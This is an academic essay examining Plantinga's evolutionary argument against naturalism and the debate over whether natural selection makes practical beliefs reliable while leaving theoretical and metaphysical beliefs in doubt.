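# Practical and theoretical beliefs in arguments about the reliability of evolved minds

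## Reliability, defeaters and the division of beliefs into domains

Philosophers have argued since Darwin about whether the mind's origin in natural selection gives people reason to trust their beliefs or to doubt them. Selection preserves traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. An ancestor who was wrong about where a predator stood could die, but a wrong theory of matter or time would have done him little harm. Natural selection may therefore have given human beings mostly true beliefs on some subjects but not on others.

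The practical domain here covers beliefs about nearby objects, animals, people and dangers, where errors could have kept our ancestors from surviving or having offspring. The theoretical domain covers the beliefs of abstract science, philosophy and metaphysics (the study of what exists at the most basic level), whose truth made little or no difference to our ancestors' survival. Reliability is the tendency of a way of forming beliefs to produce mostly true ones, and it is always relative to a range of questions and circumstances. Producing mostly true beliefs is not quite enough to make a method reliable, however. A thermometer stuck at 72 degrees Fahrenheit gives true readings in a town where it is nearly always 72, but we wouldn't call it reliable, because its reading would stay the same if the weather changed. Beliefs that would differ if the facts did are called truth-tracking.

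### Plantinga's general argument

The thermometer example comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, whose evolutionary argument against naturalism first appeared in 1991 and has dominated the debate since. In the later version in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, N is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. E is the claim that human cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, arose by the mechanisms of current evolutionary theory. R is the claim that those faculties are reliable, so that the great majority of the beliefs they produce are true. Plantinga holds that the probability of R given N and E, written P(R/N&E), is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we cannot tell what it is. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R, a reason that makes it irrational to go on believing R. Since all of that person's beliefs come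 from these faculties, she also has a defeater for every one of them, including N and E. Plantinga concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept naturalism and evolution together. He does not object to evolution itself, since God could have guided the process towards minds capable of knowledge.

The case for a low probability of reliable faculties depends on how belief relates to behaviour, because selection acts on beliefs only so far as they affect what an animal does. As an illustration, Plantinga puts at 0.7 the probability, given N and E, that the content of beliefs has no influence on behaviour, and at 0.2 the probability of reliable faculties in that case. If content does have an influence, he puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.9. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. He rightly calls the idea of real calculation here laughable.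 He also notes that if the two possibilities about content are equally likely, the result rises to 0.55, which makes reliable faculties more probable than not. The argument therefore relies a good deal on the alternative claim that the probability is inscrutable.

A defeater of this kind removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context* (Wollen, 2021) illustrates this with a clock that reads half past twelve. A trustworthy friend reports that the clock stopped months ago. It may still be half past twelve, but the clock's reading is no longer a reason to think so. *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Plantinga, 2000) gives an example in which ignorance has the same effect. An explorer on a distant planet finds a radio-like device that emits English sentences about matters she cannot check. She has no idea what made the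 device or what it is for, so on reflection she should stop believing it. Plantinga adds that the naturalist cannot remove such a defeater by testing her own faculties, because she would need those faculties to run the test and read the result.

Other philosophers dispute the step from probability to defeat. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that a person who accepts N and E may have other grounds for R, or may treat R as a basic proposition that needs no support from theory. They also suspect that many people could not say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, yet those people need not give up relativity for that reason. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the flight of birds has no bearing on relativity, while the origin of an instrument does bear on whether to trust it, as the explorer's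 case shows. Their first point still holds, since a low P(R/N&E) is decisive only for someone who has no other basis for accepting R.

How many beliefs a defeater undermines also depends on how much of their source is in doubt. For example, learning that a clock has stopped gives no reason to doubt the calendar beside it.

### Darwin's doubt

Plantinga calls the thought that P(R/N&E) is low "Darwin's Doubt", after a passage in *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, a letter Darwin wrote in the last year of his life. Graham had published *The Creed of Science*, a book on the religious and moral implications of science. Darwin confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals "are of any value or at all trustworthy", and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey. Taken alone, these words apply to every belief a person has,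 but in the letter they come directly after one particular conviction that Darwin shared with Graham, that the universe is not the result of chance.

*The Autobiography* leaves less room for the wide reading. Darwin began it for his family in 1876, and in the 1958 edition, *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin*, he describes feeling compelled to infer a First Cause with an intelligent mind. He then asks whether a mind with such lowly ancestry can "be trusted when it draws such grand conclusions". He suggests that these conclusions might be mistaken because our sense that cause and effect are necessarily connected may depend merely on inherited experience. This casts doubt on applying the habit of looking for causes to the universe as a whole, but not on using it in the circumstances that formed it.

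Eight weeks after writing to Graham, Darwin returned to the subject in a letter to the civil servant Thomas Farrer (*To T. H. Farrer 28 August 1881*). He put little or no faith in the "so-called intuitions of the human mind", but said in the same sentence that he could not doubt the mind's descent from animal minds. He was also proud of what science had achieved in fifty years. Wollen argues from these texts that Darwin doubted only abstruse metaphysical or theological beliefs and beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. The letter to Farrer is Wollen's best evidence, because Darwin would probably not have exempted evolution if he had meant to doubt everything. Plantinga himself concedes in a note that Darwin probably had religious and philosophical convictions in mind, not beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard.

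Darwin's restriction was only partial, because he never said whether the fault lay in the size of the question or in the use of intuition to answer it. The two are separate in his own work, since the theory of evolution is a very grand conclusion that he reached from evidence. Graham noticed a related gap. In *From William Graham*, a reply written before 5 August 1881, he protested that our powers of reasoning developed from animal minds in the same way, and that nobody suspects them on that account. Shared descent therefore gives no reason to treat the faculty that supplies intuitions differently. Trusting one evolved ability more than another requires some difference in how selection shaped them or in how experience checks them.

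### Why a single measure of reliability is too coarse

R, as Plantinga defines it, does not account for differences in reliability between practical and theoretical beliefs. Suppose a person has 900 practical beliefs, 95% of which are true, and 100 theoretical beliefs, 50% of which are true.

| Domain | Beliefs | Share true | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Theoretical | 100 | 50% | 50 |
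| Together | 1,000 | 90.5% | 905 |

With 90.5% of her beliefs true, this person has reliable faculties by any ordinary standard, including the minimum of three quarters that Plantinga uses in one of his calculations. Yet on theoretical questions with two possible answers, she does no better than chance. She would pass the three-quarters test even if all 100 of her theoretical beliefs were false, since 855 of her 1,000 beliefs would still be true. The overall percentage also depends on how many beliefs of each kind a person has. A philosopher with the same success rate in each domain, but with 500 practical and 500 theoretical beliefs, would have 72.5% true beliefs and fail the test.

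Naturalism and the theory of evolution are both theoretical beliefs, so someone who wants to know whether to trust her belief in naturalism learns very little from the 90.5% figure. Likewise, if her theoretical beliefs were unreliable, that would give her no reason to doubt that there is a tiger in front of her.

Fitelson and Sober make the general point against Plantinga. Human cognitive mechanisms, they observe, are reliable on some subjects, unreliable on others and of unknown reliability on still others. They propose to replace R with a conjunction, R1 & R2 & … & Rn, in which each part states how reliable people are on one subject matter or in one type of problem situation. One part might state that simple perceptual beliefs are very reliable, and another that beliefs about some remote subject are much less so. If the parts are probabilistically independent of one another given E and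 N, then

P(R1 & R2 & … & Rn | E&N) = P(R1 | E&N) × P(R2 | E&N) × … × P(Rn | E&N).

The product can be small even when the theory predicts every part well. If evolutionary naturalism gives each part a probability of 0.99, a conjunction of 100 parts has a probability of about 0.37, and one of 500 parts has a probability below 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities of enough successful predictions gives a low figure for any good theory, so a low figure for the whole conjunction doesn't count against the theory.

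The independence condition fails when two subjects draw on the same mental ability, because reliability in one is then evidence of reliability in the other. In such cases the simple product no longer holds. Much of the later disagreement about theoretical beliefs is in effect about how strongly the parts of R depend on one another.

Dividing R also changes what evolution should lead us to expect. Fitelson and Sober remark that it would be no surprise if evolution had produced highly reliable ways of forming beliefs about practical matters in creatures who are less gifted at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They doubt that traditional theism predicts this uneven profile as well as evolution does, given the evidence from psychology that human reasoning follows rules of thumb that lead to systematic error. They report that Plantinga did not object to the division and used it himself.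 They also point out that defeating R would establish little, since a person who loses her grounds for thinking that at least 90% of her beliefs are true may still have good grounds for thinking that at least half are.

Plantinga allows that human faculties may fail on the hardest questions people put to them, such as those in speculative physics. A lecture outline by Plantinga, also titled *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, lists elementary arithmetic, elementary logic and the perception of middle-sized objects among the things our faculties do best, and places contemporary cosmology near their limits. He also observes that any support survival lends to our beliefs would not extend to philosophy or highly abstract science and mathematics, since only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. These points matter little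 to the general argument, because R can be true despite local failures, but they are central to the restricted argument, a later version that claims unreliability only for metaphysical or philosophical beliefs.

### Where the boundary falls

The division into practical and theoretical beliefs sounds like a division by subject matter, and Fitelson and Sober draw it that way when they contrast practical issues with philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Subject matter is easy to recognise but explains little. Mathematics, for example, ranges from counting a herd, which is practical, to Gödel's theorems, which are theoretical, with no obvious point between them where selection would have stopped favouring reliable beliefs.

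Beliefs can also be divided by how far the circumstances in which they are formed differ from ancestral conditions. Fitelson and Sober note that a device that is reliable in the environment where it evolved may be highly unreliable in a new one. On this view, a practical belief can be as suspect as a theoretical one if the circumstances are unfamiliar enough. But this distance is hard to measure, because reasoning about a new subject may use an old procedure. Their example is modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", which may serve equally well for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. They therefore describe unreliability in theoretical matters as possible but not inevitable.

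Beliefs can also be divided by whether they are subject to feedback, meaning any consequence of error that can correct a belief or select against the ability that produced it. Graham touched on this when he admitted that intuitions, unlike the five senses, offer no way to reach a consensus on the objective facts. Experiments can supply feedback on subjects that no ancestor thought about, even though some questions as old as the species may never have had any.

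| Belief | Subject matter | Distance from ancestral conditions | Feedback on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| That tiger is close enough to attack | Practical | Small | Fast and severe |
| This car can stop before the junction | Practical | Large | Fast and severe |
| The spirits of the dead watch over us | Theoretical | Probably small | Little or none |
| Living species share common ancestors | Theoretical | Large | Through fossils, anatomy and genetics |
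| There is no God nor anything like God | Theoretical | Uncertain | Little, and disputed |

The last two rows matter most for Plantinga's conclusion. If beliefs are divided by subject matter, evolution and naturalism both count as theoretical, so a doubt about theoretical beliefs applies to both. If beliefs are divided by how far feedback can correct them, the two fall into different groups. Biologists could have learned from the evidence that they were wrong about common ancestry, but it is much less clear what would correct a mistaken naturalist. A critic who wants to cast doubt on naturalism and still use evolutionary biology as a premise therefore has to divide beliefs roughly by feedback and show that philosophical argument does not provide enough of it.

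## The case that selection favours true beliefs about objects and threats

Plantinga's general argument covers practical beliefs too, such as the belief that a tiger is nearby. Many naturalists answer that evolution gives people good reason to trust their beliefs about tigers, since an early human who took tigers for docile pets would probably have left fewer descendants than one who feared them. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, defend this answer and break its reasoning into steps that a critic can challenge one at a time.

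### From belief to offspring

An animal has to interact with its surroundings to survive and reproduce, and if it has beliefs, they guide what it does. How well an action turns out depends on the world as well as on the belief. Someone who believes that a cave is empty may walk in, and if there is a bear inside, it may kill her. True beliefs are on the whole better guides to action than false ones, so people who are often wrong about such things leave fewer offspring on average. Their children inherit some of the brain structure that produced these beliefs, though not the beliefs themselves. Structures that tend to produce false beliefs therefore become rarer over the generations.

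Even a small disadvantage has a large effect over many generations. Suppose that half a population has a slightly more error-prone version of some ability, that these individuals leave 2% fewer offspring, and that all offspring inherit their parent's version. The worse version's share falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 generations, and to less than 2% after 200. This calculation ignores chance, which can outweigh a small advantage in a small population. Boudry and Vlerick therefore state as a separate premise that natural selection is the main driving force of evolution, and they note that the philosopher Stephen Stich has challenged this premise.

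Plantinga attacks the link between true belief and successful action. He points out that animals can flee predators and find food using nerve circuits that respond to the environment without involving beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick accept this, since bacteria thrive without beliefs, but they deny that it supports his argument. Most organisms also do well without wings, yet a bird with bad wings is at a disadvantage because its ancestors came to depend on flight. Similarly, a lineage that directs its actions by beliefs needs those beliefs to be roughly true in the situations it regularly meets. Boudry and Vlerick call this adaptive path dependency.

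Plantinga also argues that a belief moves the muscles through its physical properties in the brain, and would have moved them in the same way with a different content. Selection could then shape the brain and leave the content of beliefs to chance. Boudry and Vlerick reply that this treats content as a label that anyone could attach to any brain state. If someone swaps the labels of the 3 and 4 keys on a calculator, they argue, the key now labelled "4" still represents 3 because of how it connects to the rest of the machine. A belief likewise has its content partly because of what it disposes a person to do, given her desires and other beliefs. They take an example from the philosopher Stephen Law. If some inner state, together with a strong desire for water, typically makes people walk five miles south, it is probably the belief that there is water five miles south.

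Law's point holds even if content has no causal influence on behaviour, since selection could still act on content through its link to behaviour. Plantinga put the probability of reliable faculties at only 0.2 in that case, but it should be much higher if Law is right. Boudry and Vlerick admit that contrived exceptions are possible. Someone who wrongly believed that water lay to the north could still reach it by walking south if her sense of direction were also reversed. But the two errors cancel out only while they match, and she would get lost as soon as she followed someone else's directions.

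In a different version of the argument, Plantinga accepts the tie between content and behaviour but observes that a belief has the same effect on the muscles whether it is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick rightly agree. The belief that there is a bear in the cave keeps a person outside whether or not there is a bear, but staying outside benefits her only if there is one. Plantinga's observation about the causes of a movement leaves out its results, which selection depends on.

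### Truth-tracking as a means to fitness

Critics of this case often cite Stich's remark that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths argue that contrasting truth with reproductive success is a mistake, because it treats explanations at two different levels as if they competed.

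Wilkins and Griffiths hold that forming true beliefs is how cognition raises fitness. They illustrate this with a signal that some frogs make by holding up a hind leg and waving the foot. Leg-waving is quiet, so it may avoid attracting predators, and it also works where noise would drown out a call. Biologists can sensibly ask which of these effects selection favoured. Leg-waving has evolved several times, in species that live by loud, fast-running streams, so selection probably favoured it because it works in noise. But it would make no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved because it works in noise or because it raises fitness, since working in noise is how it raises fitness. Similarly, wings raise a bird's fitness by enabling it to fly.

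The point about levels removes an objection, but it doesn't show that cognition raises fitness only by producing true beliefs. For that, Wilkins and Griffiths rely on the fact that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. Selection would have reduced tissue that uses so much oxygen if it brought no benefit, and they find it hard to see what the basic benefit could be other than truth. This argument by elimination is weaker than the point about levels because it fails wherever someone can name another specific benefit.

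At least one kind of false belief is plausibly beneficial. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection might have favoured directly. Wilkins and Griffiths report that the most plausible case they found was people's unrealistically positive view of themselves and their prospects. Boucher notes in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (2020) that this case is hard to describe as imperfect truth-tracking, because flattering beliefs give a person confidence whatever the facts are. McKay and Dennett nevertheless concluded that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances", and Boudry and Vlerick agree that directly adaptive false beliefs are hard to find.

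Wilkins and Griffiths use the term "Milvian bridge" for an argument that links true belief to practical success. The name comes from the battle of 312 AD, which Christian tradition says Constantine won because his beliefs were true. They think such an argument works for common-sense beliefs and, indirectly, for scientific ones, but not for religious ones.

### The cost of accuracy and the cost of error

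Defenders of the case expect evolved minds to be wrong some of the time. An animal that uses energy to form better beliefs has less left for making eggs or sperm and repairing its tissues. Selection will therefore favour a rule of thumb that is usually right over a more accurate method that uses too much energy. Different kinds of error also trade off against each other. With a given amount of evidence, an animal can miss fewer predators only by accepting more false alarms. Wilkins and Griffiths build both limits into their definition of optimal truth-tracking: an organism gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow, and tolerates no more error than it must to get it.

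The trade-off can make a large number of false alarms worthwhile. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass and must either flee or stay. Fleeing always succeeds, and it costs 1 unit in energy and lost feeding time whether or not a predator is there. Getting caught costs 100, and a predator always catches an animal that stays. If p is the probability that a predator made the noise, the expected cost of staying is 100p. The animal should therefore flee whenever

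100p > 1, that is, p > 1/100.

If p is 0.02 for each of 1,000 rustles, predators cause about 20 of them. Animals that always flee lose 1,000 units in total, while animals that always stay lose 2,000. Fleeing is therefore the better policy, even though 98% of the flights are unnecessary. A closer look would prevent most of these flights, but it takes time. If a predator that is present has an even chance of striking during the look, the expected loss from looking first is 1.01 units per rustle, slightly more than the 1 unit lost by fleeing immediately. Selection also limits caution, because if p is only 0.001, animals that always flee lose ten times as much as animals that always stay.

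The number of false beliefs the fleeing animal has depends on what it believes when it runs. It may believe each time that there is a predator, and 98% of these beliefs would be false. A rival that always believed the noise was the wind would be right 98% of the time but suffer twice the losses, so selection would favour the animal with fewer true beliefs. But the animal may only register a small chance of a predator, and run because getting caught would be so bad. In that case its estimate can be accurate even though nearly all its flights are unnecessary. People often act this way, as when a driver fastens her seat belt without believing that she is about to crash.

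A single flight fits both descriptions, but how the animal behaves when the stakes change can help show which is right. Suppose that fleeing now also means abandoning food worth 20 units. The animal would then lose 21 units by fleeing, so it should flee only if p is above 0.21. An animal convinced that a predator was there would still run, since losing 21 units is much better than losing 100, but one that registered a 2% chance would stay and eat. If animals run from a rustle on bare ground but ignore the same rustle beside a good meal, that is evidence that they have something like a graded estimate of risk, unless the presence of food changes what they believe.

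However, selection does not always favour accurate probability estimates. An animal that only ever faced the original choice would need to tell risks above 1 in 100 from risks below it, but would gain nothing by telling a 10% risk from a 90% one, since it should flee from both. More precise estimates become useful when the animal uses the same information for several purposes, or when the consequences of fleeing or staying vary from one occasion to the next. The argument that selection favours accurate estimates of danger is therefore stronger for creatures with varied needs and choices, such as human beings, than for creatures with one fixed response.

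### Boucher's objection

Boucher accepts that cognition can raise fitness by tracking the truth, but he denies that this defeats scepticism about everyday beliefs, because a trait can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though hardly any individual sperm does so. Boucher describes an extremely cautious predator detector that produces the belief "that's a predator" in response to anything that could conceivably be one. The detector exists because it is right on the occasions that matter, so its function is to track the truth, yet most of the beliefs it produces are false.

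Boucher gives another example from experiments by John Garcia, who fed rats a food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterwards, although the food had done them no harm. In the wild, where illness has many causes, blaming the last unfamiliar food may well be wrong more often than right. Boucher argues that our everyday beliefs could come from systems like these. To rule this out, we would need to know how severely the demands of accuracy constrained our ancestors, which we do not know. He considers the reply that humans devoted unusually large resources to their brains and so can form more true beliefs than other species, but finds it speculative.

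The predator detector is a weaker objection than it looks, partly because it counts as unreliable only if it produces the plain belief that a predator is present. The example also depends on the two errors causing very unequal losses. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the extra loss from a miss, and p the probability that a predator is present. Fleeing is then better when p is greater than F/(F + M). In the rustle example, F is 1 and M is 99, since an animal that flees from a real predator still loses 1, so the threshold is 1/100. When the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, and the best policy is to act on whatever is more probable. Many everyday judgements are closer to this case. For example, a monkey that leaps for a branch can fall because it judged the distance either too long or too short.

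An animal that runs from an imaginary predator makes one error, but it still needs to judge many other things accurately, such as where the trees are, which way is clear and how far away shelter is.

Boucher could accept all of this. He claims only that defenders of the evolutionary case have not ruled out that most commonsense beliefs resemble the predator detector's. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, an animal benefits from being right more often, but how often it can be right depends on the quality of its senses and the evidence available. We have to learn that by studying animals and people, because we can't work it out from the theory of natural selection alone.

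### The Moorean alternative

Boucher recommends defending common sense without appealing to evolution. He follows the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that we know some things, such as that we have hands, more securely than we know any premise of a sceptical argument. On this view, if a philosophical claim implies that nobody knows there are tables, we should reject the claim or deny that it has that implication, and we need no further argument that tables exist.

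Evolution then explains our success instead of justifying our belief in it. Boucher compares this to the peacock's tail. We can see that peacocks have large, bright tails without knowing the theory of evolution, but we need the theory to explain why they have them. He takes the distinction between explanation and justification from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who applied it to the human habit of generalising from very small samples. Kornblith argues that this habit, which psychologists often count as a fallacy, usually works because the world contains natural kinds whose members share many properties.

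Moore's method defends beliefs about tables, but it does not settle whether naturalism implies scepticism, which is where Plantinga and Boucher disagree. Plantinga reasons as Moore does, arguing that if naturalism implies scepticism, and scepticism is false, then naturalism is false. Boucher keeps naturalism by denying that it implies scepticism.

Moore's method also gives little guidance about which beliefs to trust. Boucher limits it to beliefs about everyday objects that involve no value judgement, although he notes that in some communities the existence of God would count as common sense. The evolutionary case gives a reason to treat belief in tables differently from belief in God, since mistakes about solid objects have consequences. Moore's method is little help with threats, because most people are uncertain what a rustle in the grass means. The evolutionary case at least predicts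 which errors they will tend to make.

### Perception and payoff

A more radical challenge comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues. They present a theorem which they take to show that selection does not favour accurate perceptions, and they conclude that our senses evolved to hide objective reality and guide useful behaviour. They compare two strategies for choosing among territories. The "Truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of each territory and chooses the one whose estimated state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the possible states of each territory, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the highest average. The same difference appears in the case of the rustle, where an animal that acted only on the most probable state,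 that no predator is present, would stay and do worse. Wilkins and Griffiths were not writing about this theorem, but their argument supplies a reply. They warn that we should not infer that cognition tracks fitness instead of truth from the fact that selection favours the highest expected value, because the value of an action depends on how the world is. The "Fitness-only" strategy itself uses the probabilities of states of the world, so its success depends on information about the world. This reply is effective against the idea that useful perception can do without such information. It is less effective against the group's further claim that the world need not contain anything like the objects and colours we perceive, since a creature could respond well to its surroundings through signals that do not resemble them. However, the model fixes the organism's needs and the kind of action it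 is taking. An animal with several needs does better if it can perceive how much water there is than if it perceives only how good the water is for one purpose, because water that is good to drink may also be deep enough to drown in.

### Whether there are trees

Some metaphysicians doubt that trees and dogs exist as we think of them. They agree that there are atoms arranged in the shape of a tree, but question whether those atoms make up a further thing, a tree. Others hold that far more objects exist than people recognise, including "trogs", each made up of a dog and a tree trunk. In *Objects*, Daniel Korman defends the ordinary view that there are dogs and tree trunks but no trogs.

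In *Conservatism, Counterexamples and Debunking*, a later reply to critics, Korman (2020) develops the argument that most threatens his own position. It starts from a suspicion that the ordinary view of objects is too convenient. He quotes the metaphysician Theodore Sider, for whom it would be "nothing short of a miracle if reality just happened to match our conceptual scheme". Selection seems to explain why we have that scheme whether or not it is correct. Seeing tree-shaped arrangements of atoms as single objects helped our ancestors, and it would have helped them just as much if the atoms did not form any further object.

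Korman supports the argument with an analogy. Maria sees an image of a distant planet with red objects on its surface. She then learns that the camera recorded only shades of grey, that red and blue produce the same shade, and that a computer program always displays this shade as red because red ink was cheaper when its makers wrote it. She has no particular reason to think the objects are blue, but she should stop believing that red objects caused the image. The eye likewise receives a pattern of shapes and colours that would be the same whether there was a tree or merely atoms arranged like one. If we see a tree because seeing one was useful to our ancestors, it seems we should stop believing that trees cause our beliefs about trees.

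Korman admits he is unsure exactly why Maria should give up her belief. He also warns that it is difficult to get from doubting that trees cause our beliefs to doubting that there are trees. In his own defence of these beliefs, he argues that we have a form of contact with the facts about objects, which he calls apprehension, so these facts help to explain why we divide the world as we do. This is a large commitment, and natural selection does not support it, because those facts made no difference to survival.

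In *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, Bagwell objects that the evolutionary argument against ordinary objects such as trees defeats itself, because it relies on evolutionary biology, which depends on our beliefs about objects such as animals and plants. He argues that opponents of ordinary objects cannot easily escape this problem, appealing to multiple realizability, which means that things with very different physical make-up can belong to the same higher-level kind. If he is right, someone who denies that animals exist cannot use their evolution to explain why we believe in them. That would defeat the argument, though it would not by itself show that trees exist. In *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*, Gładziejewski (2021) tries to provide positive support, starting from the view that perception is a form of approximate probabilistic inference.

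The dispute over whether a tree is a single object or only atoms in the shape of a tree makes no practical difference, since a person who walks into it gets hurt either way. Errors about the position of the trunk bring immediate feedback, but an error about whether the trunk is a single object brings none. An everyday sentence such as "there is a tree in front of me" can therefore express both a practical belief, that something solid of a certain shape stands there, and a theoretical belief about what kinds of object exist.

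### Which practical beliefs the case supports

The argument from selection supports some beliefs much better than others, depending on which errors have consequences.

| Question | Effect of errors on survival | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| How far away is that branch? | Harmful in both directions | Estimates that are usually close to the truth |
| Is there a predator in the grass? | Misses cost far more than false alarms | Good sorting of risky situations from safe ones, with many false alarms |
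| How capable am I? | Overestimates may sometimes help | Accuracy only where misjudgement is dangerous |
| Is a tree one object, or only atoms arranged like one? | None | Neither answer |

The case is strongest for beliefs about where things are, how they are moving and what they can do to a body, in surroundings like those in which the relevant abilities evolved. For threats, selection favours treating situations differently when their risks differ enough to matter, but it does not ensure that most alarms are true. Boucher's objection still applies to any claim about the exact share of beliefs that are true, which we can establish only by observation.

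Selection does not require people to understand why things behave as they do. A hunter can judge correctly where a thrown stone will land while holding a mistaken theory of motion. People may also describe their surroundings in categories peculiar to our species. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that other animals see ultraviolet colours that we cannot, and that neither way of sorting things is arbitrary, because real differences constrain both. They also mention the physicist Arthur Eddington, who contrasted the solid writing table of everyday life with the table of physics, which is mostly empty space. Someone who believes the table will hold her weight is right on either description.

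## The restricted argument against naturalism

The evolutionary case for practical beliefs does not support naturalism, since our ancestors' survival did not depend on being right about whether there is a God. The restricted argument starts from this point. Its defenders can accept that selection made people good at judging distances and dangers, and still hold that a person who accepts naturalism and evolution has no right to trust her belief in naturalism.

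### Plantinga's statement of 2012

Early in 2012 John Wilkins criticised the general argument on his blog, and Plantinga answered on a blog run by Maryann Spikes. Wilkins (2012), in *Plantinga’s EAAN revisited*, reproduces the argument from that answer (EAAN is short for "evolutionary argument against naturalism"). N and E mean what they meant before, but R is now the claim that human cognitive faculties are reliable about metaphysical beliefs. The argument has four premises:

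1. The probability of R given N and E is low.
2. If a person believes N&E and recognises that this probability is low, she has an undefeated defeater for R.
3. An undefeated defeater for R is also an undefeated defeater for each of that person's metaphysical beliefs.
4. N&E is a metaphysical belief.

A defeater is undefeated if the person has no further reason that restores her trust. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts N&E and sees that the first premise is true cannot rationally keep accepting N&E.

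According to Streitfeld (2012), in *More On Plantinga's (Revised) EAAN*, Plantinga credits the restricted argument to the philosopher Richard Otte, who proposed it well after the general argument appeared. Plantinga told Streitfeld by email that he regards the two as separate arguments and accepts both.

The blog post *Plantinga and the weak EAAN* (2014) quotes another passage, in which Plantinga describes a weaker form of his argument that covers philosophical as well as metaphysical beliefs. His examples include the belief that Plato was right about the forms, the belief that there is objective right and wrong, and naturalism itself. He says "it doesn't seem to matter, for fitness", whether a person holds such beliefs.

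Neither form is meant to show that naturalism is false. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, stresses that Plantinga's argument in general is about whether a person can rationally believe naturalism. There might be no God even if nobody could rationally be sure of it.

### What the narrower claim gains

Much of the dispute over the general argument concerns hypothetical people who run from tigers for absurd reasons, but the restricted argument doesn't depend on resolving that dispute. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, says that the general argument works only if there is no conceptual link between what people believe and how they behave. The restricted argument doesn't require this. Even if Law is right that beliefs about where to find water have such a link to behavior, believing that numbers exist doesn't lead anyone to go in a particular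 direction.

The restriction also answers an objection from Wallis (2012) in *two objections to Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*. Wallis argues that reason cannot oblige us to stop relying on our cognitive faculties, because we could not rationally do so. But a person can suspend judgement about metaphysics and carry on with her life, as many agnostics do.

The restricted argument needs two claims that the general argument does not. Its defenders must show that naturalism is among the doubtful beliefs, which was unnecessary when every belief was in doubt. They must also show that natural selection did not influence the accuracy of metaphysical beliefs.

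Plantinga's remark about fitness needs correcting, because holding a metaphysical belief can matter a great deal to fitness. Wilkins (2012), in *What, however, is the EAAN?*, points out that someone who rejects her society's god may lose business and employment, and that people have died for their view of what happens to the bread in the Eucharist. Disagreeing with their neighbours endangered these people, whichever side was right. The first premise should therefore rest on the claim that the truth of such beliefs made no difference to fitness, even where holding them did.

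### Versions by Crisp, McNabb and Blondé

Thomas Crisp gives a version of the argument in "On Naturalistic Metaphysics", a chapter of *The Blackwell Companion to Naturalism* (ed. Clark, 2016). According to the blog post *Thomas Crisp's evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2021), Crisp claims that, given naturalism and evolution, the probability that our beliefs about abstract metaphysics are reliable is inscrutable. He argues that human minds have changed little since the Stone Age, when such beliefs would have been useless. Naturalism is itself such a belief, so a naturalist cannot rely on her faculties when she judges it to be true.

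Unlike Plantinga in 2012, Crisp claims that the probability is inscrutable rather than low, and he applies the argument only to abstract metaphysics. The belief that other people have minds is metaphysical on some definitions, but it guides nearly everything people do together, so Crisp's reason for doubt may not apply to it.

In *Defeating Naturalism*, McNabb (2015) reformulates Plantinga's argument in answer to Law. He imagines a desert nomad who believes he will shrivel up without a magic potion that a kindly demigod has hidden underground. The potion is water, and the nomad walks to the right place to drink it. McNabb notes that Law could reply that the nomad is still right about where to go. He therefore suggests that a defender of the argument could grant Law beliefs of that kind and focus on metaphysical beliefs, which are less closely connected to truth.

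McNabb's example is Paul, a character from Plantinga's work who meets a tiger. Paul believes that he has free will and that he is morally obliged to protect his family. He attacks the tiger, and his children escape and grow up to have children. The attack helps pass on his genes even if nobody has free will or moral obligations and, McNabb adds, even if there are no physical objects. McNabb applies the same reasoning to religion. Belief in God might have spread because it comforted people and united groups. In other circumstances, religious quarrels might have split groups, and people inclined towards naturalism might have left more descendants. Since selection could have produced either belief whether or not it was true, he sees no way for a naturalist to know which is true.

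On Plantinga's account, selection ignored metaphysical beliefs, whereas on McNabb's it may have favoured some of them for benefits unrelated to truth. That would be a different and stronger reason for doubt, but only about the beliefs that selection favoured, and nobody has shown that naturalism is one of them. McNabb does not say that it is, and his story about religious quarrels is only a possibility.

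Blondé (2023) divides intelligence into two kinds in *EVAAN*, short for "empirical verification argument against naturalism". People with "reliably verifiable" intelligence have beliefs that are often true when someone can check them. Blondé suggests that early humans increasingly chose leaders and mates for this ability. Someone who announced that swans were blue would have looked foolish as soon as others saw a swan. A cow loses nothing by mistaking an electric fence for a poisonous snake, because no other cow will ever hear about it. The second kind, metaphysical intelligence, is the ability to reach true beliefs that no one can check in this way. Blondé argues that if naturalism and evolution are true, people lack it.

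Blondé offers a reason for trusting beliefs that had nothing to do with predators or food. If people chose companions partly because they were right about things that could be checked, selection could have favoured accuracy about almost anything that others could observe. Blondé admits that this is a "just-so story", an account of the evolutionary past that fits the facts but lacks independent evidence. He intends it only to match Plantinga's own stories about false but useful beliefs.

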